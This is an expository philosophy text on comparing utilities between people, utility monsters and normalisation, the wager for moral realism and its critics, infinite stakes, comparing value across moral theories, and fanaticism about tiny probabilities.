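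Amartya Sen also worried that a person's utilities needn't measure how bad pain is for her. Suppose Ann is indifferent between one hour of pain and a gamble with a 40% chance of two hours and a 60% chance of none. Her utilities are the same whether the second hour would be worse for her than the first, or the hours are equally bad and she dislikes risk.

The second premise, independence, can also be questioned. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and giving it to either would be equally good. Many people think tossing a coin would be better still. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that independence rules this out, since under independence a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. Defenders of the premise can answer that "Ben gets the drug after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets the drug because the doctor likes him". This reply saves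 independence by describing the outcomes more fully, as Broome does in the case of the woman with the cars.

### From zero to one

To stop people inflating their numbers, we can simply put everyone's utilities on the same scale, with 0 for the person's worst outcome and 1 for the best. Oesterheld mentions that limiting utilities to an interval such as 0 to 1 makes this normalisation possible. In the town, Ann now gives the pool 1 and the library 0, Ben does the reverse, and they tie. Multiplying Ann's numbers by a million no longer changes the result, because normalising them divides by a million again.

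The scale treats people equally in one respect, but it doesn't measure how much each person would gain or lose. Perhaps Ann needs the pool to recover from a spinal injury and Ben only slightly prefers reading to swimming. If the pool and the library are the only outcomes on the scale, his preference counts for as much as hers.

If the scale included everything that might ever happen to Ann and Ben, Ben's slight preference would take up only a small part of his range, but the result would depend on options that nobody is considering. Suppose Ben would like an opera house ten times as much as the library, Ann would like it no more than the library, and the town could never afford one. Adding the opera house to the scale lowers Ben's utility for the library from 1 to 0.1, so the pool now wins by 1 to 0.1.

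Normalisation is easier to defend as a way of sharing influence. *VNM expected utility theory* describes sharing this kind of utility as sharing power, not welfare. Voting works the same way, since each person gets one vote however much they care about the election. That may be a fair way to settle a dispute about a pool, but it isn't evidence about which outcome is best. Normalisation also doesn't stop every utility monster. The preferences of a machine that feels nothing and only makes paperclips can be scaled from 0 to 1 just as Ben's can. If each copy of the machine gets its own scale, whoever can build a million copies will win every decision.

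### What would have to be true of minds

It can be a fact that Ann would gain more from the pool than Ben would from the library only if they both have some quantity that matters and comes in comparable units. We don't need to be able to say who is happier overall, because adding up utilities only requires comparing gains and losses.

The obvious candidate is the intensity of an experience. The nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth proposed using the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as the unit and treating all such increases as equal. Psychologists could then try to measure pleasure in these units. But suppose one person can distinguish forty levels of warmth in a bath and another can distinguish ten. A hot bath isn't necessarily four times as good for the first, who may just be better at telling pleasures apart. Willingness to pay is easier to measure, but it depends on how much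 money people have. Brain activity may turn out to be a better guide, but to find out which activity goes with more intense feeling, researchers have to rely on what people report.

Some comparisons are still possible. Nobody seriously doubts that a man whose clothes are on fire is worse off than a man with a paper cut. The two men have similar nerves and brains but behave very differently, and any theory on which the paper cut might be worse would have to explain away much of this evidence. It supports rough comparisons between people, but not a ratio as exact as a million to one, and such evidence is weaker for lobsters and weaker still for machines.

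Whether a monster's pleasure is a million times as intense as ours is a fact about the monster, which we can't change by choosing larger numbers. But even if its pleasure were that intense, this alone wouldn't oblige us to give it the cake. An egoist could accept the fact and still keep his slice. To show that he has reason to give it up, we would also need something like Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good is no more important than another's.

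## Does a small chance of objective value outweigh everything else?

Someone who thinks that moral realism is probably false may still decide to act as if it were true. She reasons that if it is false, nothing matters, so she loses nothing by acting as if it were true. This argument, called the wager for realism, resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that betting on God is sensible even if God probably doesn't exist.

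Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, writes the wager as a sum in order to attack it. If P is the probability that realism is true, the expected value of an action is:

P × (value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × (value if realism is false)

If nothing matters unless realism is true, the second value is zero for every action, so only the first term can differ between actions. The size of P then doesn't affect the choice, as long as P is above zero.

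### What the zero does

Leo has enough money for one good deed. He can pay for an operation on his neighbour's knee, or he can protect a beautiful valley that nobody will ever see. Suppose that if realism is true, Moore was right about unseen beauty, and the valley is worth 10 and the operation 5. Leo himself doesn't care about unseen valleys, and he gives realism a probability of 1%. With zero for the second value, the results are:

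- valley: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1
- operation: 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.05

So he protects the valley. But perhaps his neighbour's being able to walk still counts for something if realism is false, because she wants to walk and Leo cares about her. Let it count for 0.1, a fiftieth of its value under realism:

- valley: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1
- operation: 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.149

Now he pays for the operation, as he would at any second value above about 0.05. If he thought realism had only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, a second value of 0.000006 would be enough. So the less likely realism is, the more the wager depends on the second value being exactly zero.

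In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, the philosopher Jacob Ross (2006) defends ignoring theories on which nothing is at stake. He asks which ethical theories we should accept as a basis for action, and these needn't be the ones we find most likely. He considers both a theory's probability and its "disparity", the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. Suppose a theory with a probability of 10% gives three options the values 90, 0 and 0, and a rival with a probability of 90% gives them 4, 6 and 4. The disparities are 90 and 2. Multiplied by the probabilities, they become 9 and 1.8, so more is at stake on the less likely theory. If a theory makes every action exactly as good as every other, its disparity is zero, and Ross concludes that we should reject it for practical purposes however probable it is.

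This seems right about theories of that kind. If all Leo's options are equally good, he can't go wrong by protecting the valley. But few anti-realists think all options are equally good. Most think that no option is good in the realist's sense, and that Leo may still have plenty of grounds for preferring one to another.

### Modesty in both directions

Tomasik first replied that moral realism is too confused to bet on. He compared betting on it to praying to an Omnibenevolent Square Circle because it might do unlimited good in return. The usual answer is that many philosophers accept realism, while hardly any believe in square circles, so someone who can't make sense of realism should allow that they may have misunderstood it.

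Tomasik replies that anyone who defers a little to realists out of modesty should also defer a little to anti-realists. Most anti-realists think that even if realism is false, things still matter to them and to other people, much as atheists go on caring about kindness without God. Suppose Leo gives a 10% chance to their view that the operation would matter just as much if realism were false. The second term for the operation is then 0.99 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.495, nearly five times the valley's total.

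Jacy Reese objected that realism is by definition about what does matter and what we should worry about. If so, anti-realists who say that things matter "to us" have changed the subject from whether anything matters in the realist's sense. Tomasik admits this is technically correct, but compares the objection to insisting that "I have you in my heart" requires a full-sized copy of a person inside the speaker's chest.

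A better answer is that Leo can accept the definition and still care whether his neighbour walks. If "matters" just means "matters objectively", then nothing matters if realism is false, but he needs a further argument for basing his decisions only on what matters in that sense.

Tomasik also asks why anyone would care about objective morality. He thinks that if it turned out to require eating live babies, people would regard it as an evil to get rid of. Realists can reply that objective morality couldn't require this, just as two and two couldn't make five. But a wagerer who is sure of this is relying heavily on her moral feelings, which by her own argument count for nothing unless realism is true.

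### Martha's offers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an imaginary deal to test the idea that nothing matters if non-naturalist realism is false. An angel who knows the truth about metaethics will give you $100 if realism is true, but will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Suppose you accept the idea and give realism a probability of 1%. The deal is then worth as much as one dollar for certain, so you should take it.

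Most people would refuse. Carlsmith suggests two explanations. You may find it more likely than you thought that things matter in a purely natural world, or you may not want anybody to burn even if it doesn't matter. Either way, giving zero weight to the case where realism is false misrepresents how you make decisions. A wagerer could answer that you refuse because you are secretly confident of realism, even while trying to imagine it false, but someone that confident would have little need for a wager.

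The deal tests what people think is at stake if realism is false. It isn't evidence for or against realism, and it doesn't refute someone who would accept the deal.

Martha also has two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. Suppose you give a probability of 10% to non-naturalist realism, 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% to nihilism, the view that nothing matters. If you count only lives that matter, the buttons are worth:

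- red: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 lives
- blue: 0.01 × N lives

On the wagerer's numbers, the two buttons are equally good when N, the number of people the blue button would save, is 10. If the blue button would save nine, the wagerer should press the red one, choosing a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine. A wagerer who also thinks that lives matter ten times as much under non-naturalist realism should press the red button even when the blue one would save 99. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if N were well below 1, say for half a chance of saving one life.

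### Wanting things in a world without "should"

In another version of the deal, you get the $100 if nihilism is false, and the burning happens only if nihilism is true. Even here, Carlsmith doesn't think it is obvious that you should accept. Nihilists believe there are no facts about what anyone should care about, so they don't believe that anyone should be indifferent, and they can still want very much not to burn.

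Carlsmith illustrates this with three tribes that guard the same kind of temple. The first tribe believes that a god floats above its temples, and the second believes that the god simply is the temples. The third no longer believes in the god, but it loves its temples and would fight to protect them. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the first two tribes' temples if he can burn down a thousand belonging to the third. If the tribes agree to consider only what is good for the god, they will accept, because burning the third tribe's temples would not harm a god.

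Realists may object that to decide is to ask what one should do, so wants that no objective reason supports shouldn't count. That may be right if realism is true, but Leo doesn't know whether it is, and a rule that counts only objective reasons favours realism before he starts calculating. Gloor similarly argues that the wager begs the question because there is no neutral way to compare objective reasons with the things people care about. A rule that gives weight to people's wants isn't neutral either, but it fits what most people care about, and the wager was supposed to persuade people who doubt realism.

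Gloor accepts that the wager works for someone who cares only about doing what is objectively right. *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)* (Gloor, 2020) shows where this may lead. Bob has built a superintelligent machine and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. The machine answers that the idea makes no sense, but that there is a 0.2% chance it is wrong about this in a way a well-informed Bob would care about. Bob is relieved and wants it to act on that chance, saying he doesn't care what happens in the other 99.8% of cases.

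But the 0.2% covers many hypotheses about what objective goodness might be. Bob would have to decide how much weight to give each, even though he turned to objective morality to avoid relying on his own judgement. Investigating them all could also use up most of the universe's resources. Leo has the same problem on a smaller scale. He assumed that realism would favour the valley, but some realists think unseen beauty is worthless.

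### Is it safer to believe that something matters?

Kahane's *If Nothing Matters* (2017) offers a wager about what to believe. He thinks many philosophers are too relaxed about nihilism, because they assume people who came to believe it would carry on as before. But we usually stop caring about things we decide are worthless. A man who concludes that birdwatching is pointless will probably give it up. If he concluded that everything was pointless, Kahane argues, he would lose most of his concerns, though perhaps not simple drives such as hunger and the wish to avoid pain.

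As an extreme case, Kahane describes patients whose brain damage has left them almost without motivation. One of them, a former professor, would sit motionless until his doctor asked him a question. When the doctor asked what he had been thinking about, he said "nothing". Kahane doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would do this to anyone, but he thinks that sincere belief in nihilism could be something close to death. His wager then looks like this:

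| | Nothing matters | Some things matter |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that some things matter | Neither good nor bad | We can respond to what matters |
| Believe that nothing matters | Neither good nor bad | We lose our concerns and fail to respond |

If nothing matters, falsely believing that something does can't be bad for us, but if some things do matter, believing in nihilism could be disastrous. Kahane concludes that we have a practical reason to avoid believing in nihilism even if it is almost certainly true.

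Kahane's prediction about nihilists is hard to test. Some error theorists appear to lead ordinary lives, and he suggests that they may accept only moral nihilism or may not really believe what they say. But if anyone who carries on as before is not counted as a real nihilist, no observation could show that the prediction is wrong.

He does avoid the mistake of giving the outcomes under nihilism a value of zero. Zero is a position on a scale of value, and if nihilism is true there is no such scale. The original sum therefore has no answer, because 99% of "no value at all" is not zero and can't be added to 0.1. O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, reports that Jeffrey used this point to object to wagers like Kahane's. O'Neill replies that Kahane doesn't need to add anything up. He only has to compare the two beliefs within each column, and in the first column neither is better.

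The second column is more of a problem. Pascal's critics pointed out that there might be a god who punishes people for believing in the Christian one. According to O'Neill, Peterson raised a similar objection to Kahane. If some things matter but we are badly wrong about what they are, a nihilist who does nothing may do less harm than an energetic person with terrible values. Kahane replies that our values are somewhat more likely to be broadly right than wildly wrong. This is reasonable if we are already fairly confident in them. But the safer choice is then no longer at least as good in every case, and someone who doubts all her values can't use his reply.

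### Parfit's Wager

Parfit included a related argument in *On What Matters*. It concerns irreducibly normative truths, which are truths about what we ought to do or believe that we can't restate as facts about the natural world. It goes roughly like this:

1. If there are such truths, one of them is that we ought to believe that there are.
2. If there are no such truths, there is nothing that we ought to believe.
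3. So it might be true that we ought to believe in such truths, and it could not be true that we ought not to.
4. So we rationally ought to believe in them.

O'Neill describes how Beardsley, who calls this Parfit's Wager, developed it into a proof. Beardsley adds the principle that we have at least some reason to choose an option if it gives us our only chance of the best result, protects us from the worst, and can't turn out worse than the alternatives at their best. Believing in normative truths seems to meet these conditions, so we have a reason to believe in them. That reason would itself be a normative truth, so there is at least one.

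This argument seems too quick. Someone who doubts that there are any reasons will also doubt a principle about when we have them. O'Neill also questions the first step. Perhaps our only reason is to make the world as purple as possible, and the best way to do so is to have a hypnotist make us passionate about purple but remove our belief in normative truths. This is absurd, but a sceptic who has suspended judgement about what our reasons would be can't rule it out.

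O'Neill proposes a weaker wager in which the sceptic doesn't have to believe anything. She can just try to comply with whatever reasons she may have. If she has none, trying does no harm, and if she has some, trying makes her more likely to comply with them. This is more convincing, mainly because it recommends so little. The sceptic still doesn't know what her reasons might be, and for all she knows, her only reason is to avoid some trivial act.

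### Infinite stakes

Some supporters of the wager believe that objective reasons count infinitely more than anything people merely care about. On that view, Leo can admit that the operation has some value even if realism is false and still protect the valley, because one per cent of infinity is infinite and outweighs any finite value in the second term.

But half of infinity is also infinite, and so is a trillionth of it. Suppose Leo knows of a monastery where he would have a 90% chance of achieving an infinitely valuable good. He could go there, or he could toss a coin forty times and go only if it landed heads every time. Both plans have infinite expected value. So does staying at home, if there is any chance that he will achieve the good by accident. He would do better to go, but the calculation ranks all three plans equally.

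Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses a proposal to replace ∞ with ω, an infinite number from a system in which 0.9 × ω is greater than 0.5 × ω. This gives Leo a reason to go straight to the monastery. But any ordinary fraction of ω, however small, is still greater than every finite number, so even the least likely infinite good outweighs every finite one.

Other things besides objective value might also have infinite weight. Carlsmith asks whether the commands of a God who created reality might count for even more than objective reasons, if those reasons count for more because they are part of the fabric of reality. He also imagines a spaghetti monster that claims unimaginably great authority for its commands. If we give such views any probability, we have to include them in the calculation.

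Some theories that assign infinite value will conflict. For nearly any action, an open-minded person will give a tiny probability to a theory on which it is infinitely good and a tiny probability to a theory on which it is infinitely bad. The expected value calculation then contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Baker points out that this leaves every option without an expected value, so the calculation can't guide even everyday choices such as whether to have breakfast.

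We could instead take each option's probability of an infinitely good result, subtract its probability of an infinitely bad one, and choose the option with the biggest difference. Baker thinks this rule is intolerable. Suppose one option guarantees an astronomically large but finite amount of good. The other almost guarantees an enormous amount of suffering, but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinitely good result and an even smaller chance of an infinitely bad one. The rule chooses the second option, because its difference is slightly above zero and the first option's is zero.

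### Comparing value across moral theories

Finite stakes have problems too. Baker describes a woman who can avoid a little awkwardness by lying. She gives Kantian ethics, which forbids lying, a probability of one third, and utilitarianism two thirds. The numbers represent how strong her moral reasons are on each theory, which Baker calls "choiceworthiness":

| | Kantian ethics (1/3) | Utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
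|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

So she should tell the truth, although she thinks lying is probably right. But if we multiply the utilitarian numbers by 1,000, truth-telling scores 670 and lying scores 1,300. The total changes although utilitarianism's advice stays the same, as happened when the council multiplied Ann's utilities.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest that many moral theories measure choiceworthiness on a universal scale. On their view, every theory also has "amplified" versions, with the same verdicts and explanations but higher stakes. Baker argues that we can't rule these out by the usual methods, because their verdicts are as plausible as the original theory's and they are no more complicated. Some philosophers would let us ignore theories we know to be false, but Baker doubts that we know this about all the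 amplified ones.

A very unlikely theory can dominate a decision if it is amplified enough. Suppose a moderate theory has a probability of 99.999% and values option A at 10 and option B at 5. An extreme theory has a probability of 0.001% and values A at 5 and B at 1,000,000. The expected values are about 10 for A and 15 for B, so the extreme theory determines the choice.

### Giving every theory an equal say

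To prevent this, we can rescale each theory's numbers before combining them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose variance normalisation for theories without a common scale. We stretch or compress each theory's numbers for the available options until their variance, a measure of their spread, is 1. Theories with the same probability then have the same influence.

When there are only two options, this gives them the same gap on every theory that prefers one to the other. In the woman's case, the Kantian gap of 110 and the utilitarian gap of 1 both become 2. Measured from the middle of each gap, the options score:

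- truth: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3
- lie: 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3

So she lies, and multiplying the utilitarian numbers by 1,000 does not change her decision. The extreme theory also no longer dominates, because it now has only 0.001% of the influence.

Baker agrees that normalisation avoids fanaticism, but he thinks it isn't worth doing because it also removes real differences in what is at stake. He imagines someone who gives equal probability to Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and to Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. Once the two views are normalised, she has as much reason to go bowling as to support famine relief. Baker concludes that normalisation doesn't make maximising expected choiceworthiness a viable approach.

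It doesn't remove the zeros from the wager for realism either. If a theory makes all options equally good, there is no spread to stretch, so its numbers stay the same. Realism therefore still decides everything if we represent anti-realism by zeros. If we instead represent anti-realism by what Leo cares about, his concerns have 99% of the influence, so his neighbour gets her operation.

Another option is to put a ceiling on the numbers, so that enormous values count for little more than large ones. This works for the extreme theory. But in an example from Baker, one theory has 100,000 at stake and another has 10,000. With a ceiling of 100, both gaps shrink to about 100, and a 51% chance of the second theory outweighs a 49% chance of the first. We may also be uncertain whether to use a ceiling at all, and if we weigh that uncertainty by what is at stake, the enormous numbers return.

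### Should anyone bet on tiny probabilities?

The best-known case against fanaticism is Pascal's Mugging. A stranger promises to do an enormous amount of good if you give him your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough, handing over the wallet maximises expected value. Most people think this shows that something is wrong with the theory.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. Suppose you are about to die but have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999, and keeps making offers, multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 each time. Every exchange looks good. But after 50,000 exchanges, your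 ticket works with a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>, so you will almost certainly die today.

If you accept every exchange, you are gambling your life on a minute probability. If you refuse one, you pass up a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third option is to give up transitivity and deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unattractive.

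Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that the fanatical answer is the least bad. One of his arguments is against avoiding fanaticism by saying that additional good counts for less the more good the world already contains. On this view, whether we should risk one life for a small chance of saving a great many depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The right choice may therefore depend on what archaeologists learn about them, even though nothing we do can affect their lives.

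Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't work well either. Baker mentions Isaacs's objection that this would make a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as good as a guaranteed penny. But Baker thinks that fanaticism counts heavily against any theory that leads to it. He points out that people who are uncertain about morality can avoid calculating expected value. They can follow the theory they find most likely, or imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability and the members bargain over what to do. The drawback of the first approach is that someone with 51% confidence in a theory would always follow it, even when almost nothing is at stake according to that theory.

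Christian Tarsney defends a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025). He argues that if we reject every fanatical gamble, we must give up at least one of three very plausible principles, such as the principle that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But he thinks that arguing people are required to accept such gambles takes less plausible premises. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these options unranked, so that neither accepting nor refusing is a mistake.

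Even if Wilkinson is right, realists can't use his conclusion without showing that much more is at stake if realism is true. A fanatic accepts a tiny probability only in exchange for an enormous gain. Carlsmith suggests that if someone would value the same things whether or not realism is true, the natural assumption is that a life counts equally in both cases. A 1% chance that realism is true and one life is saved would then be worth much less than a 99% chance that realism is false and one life is saved.
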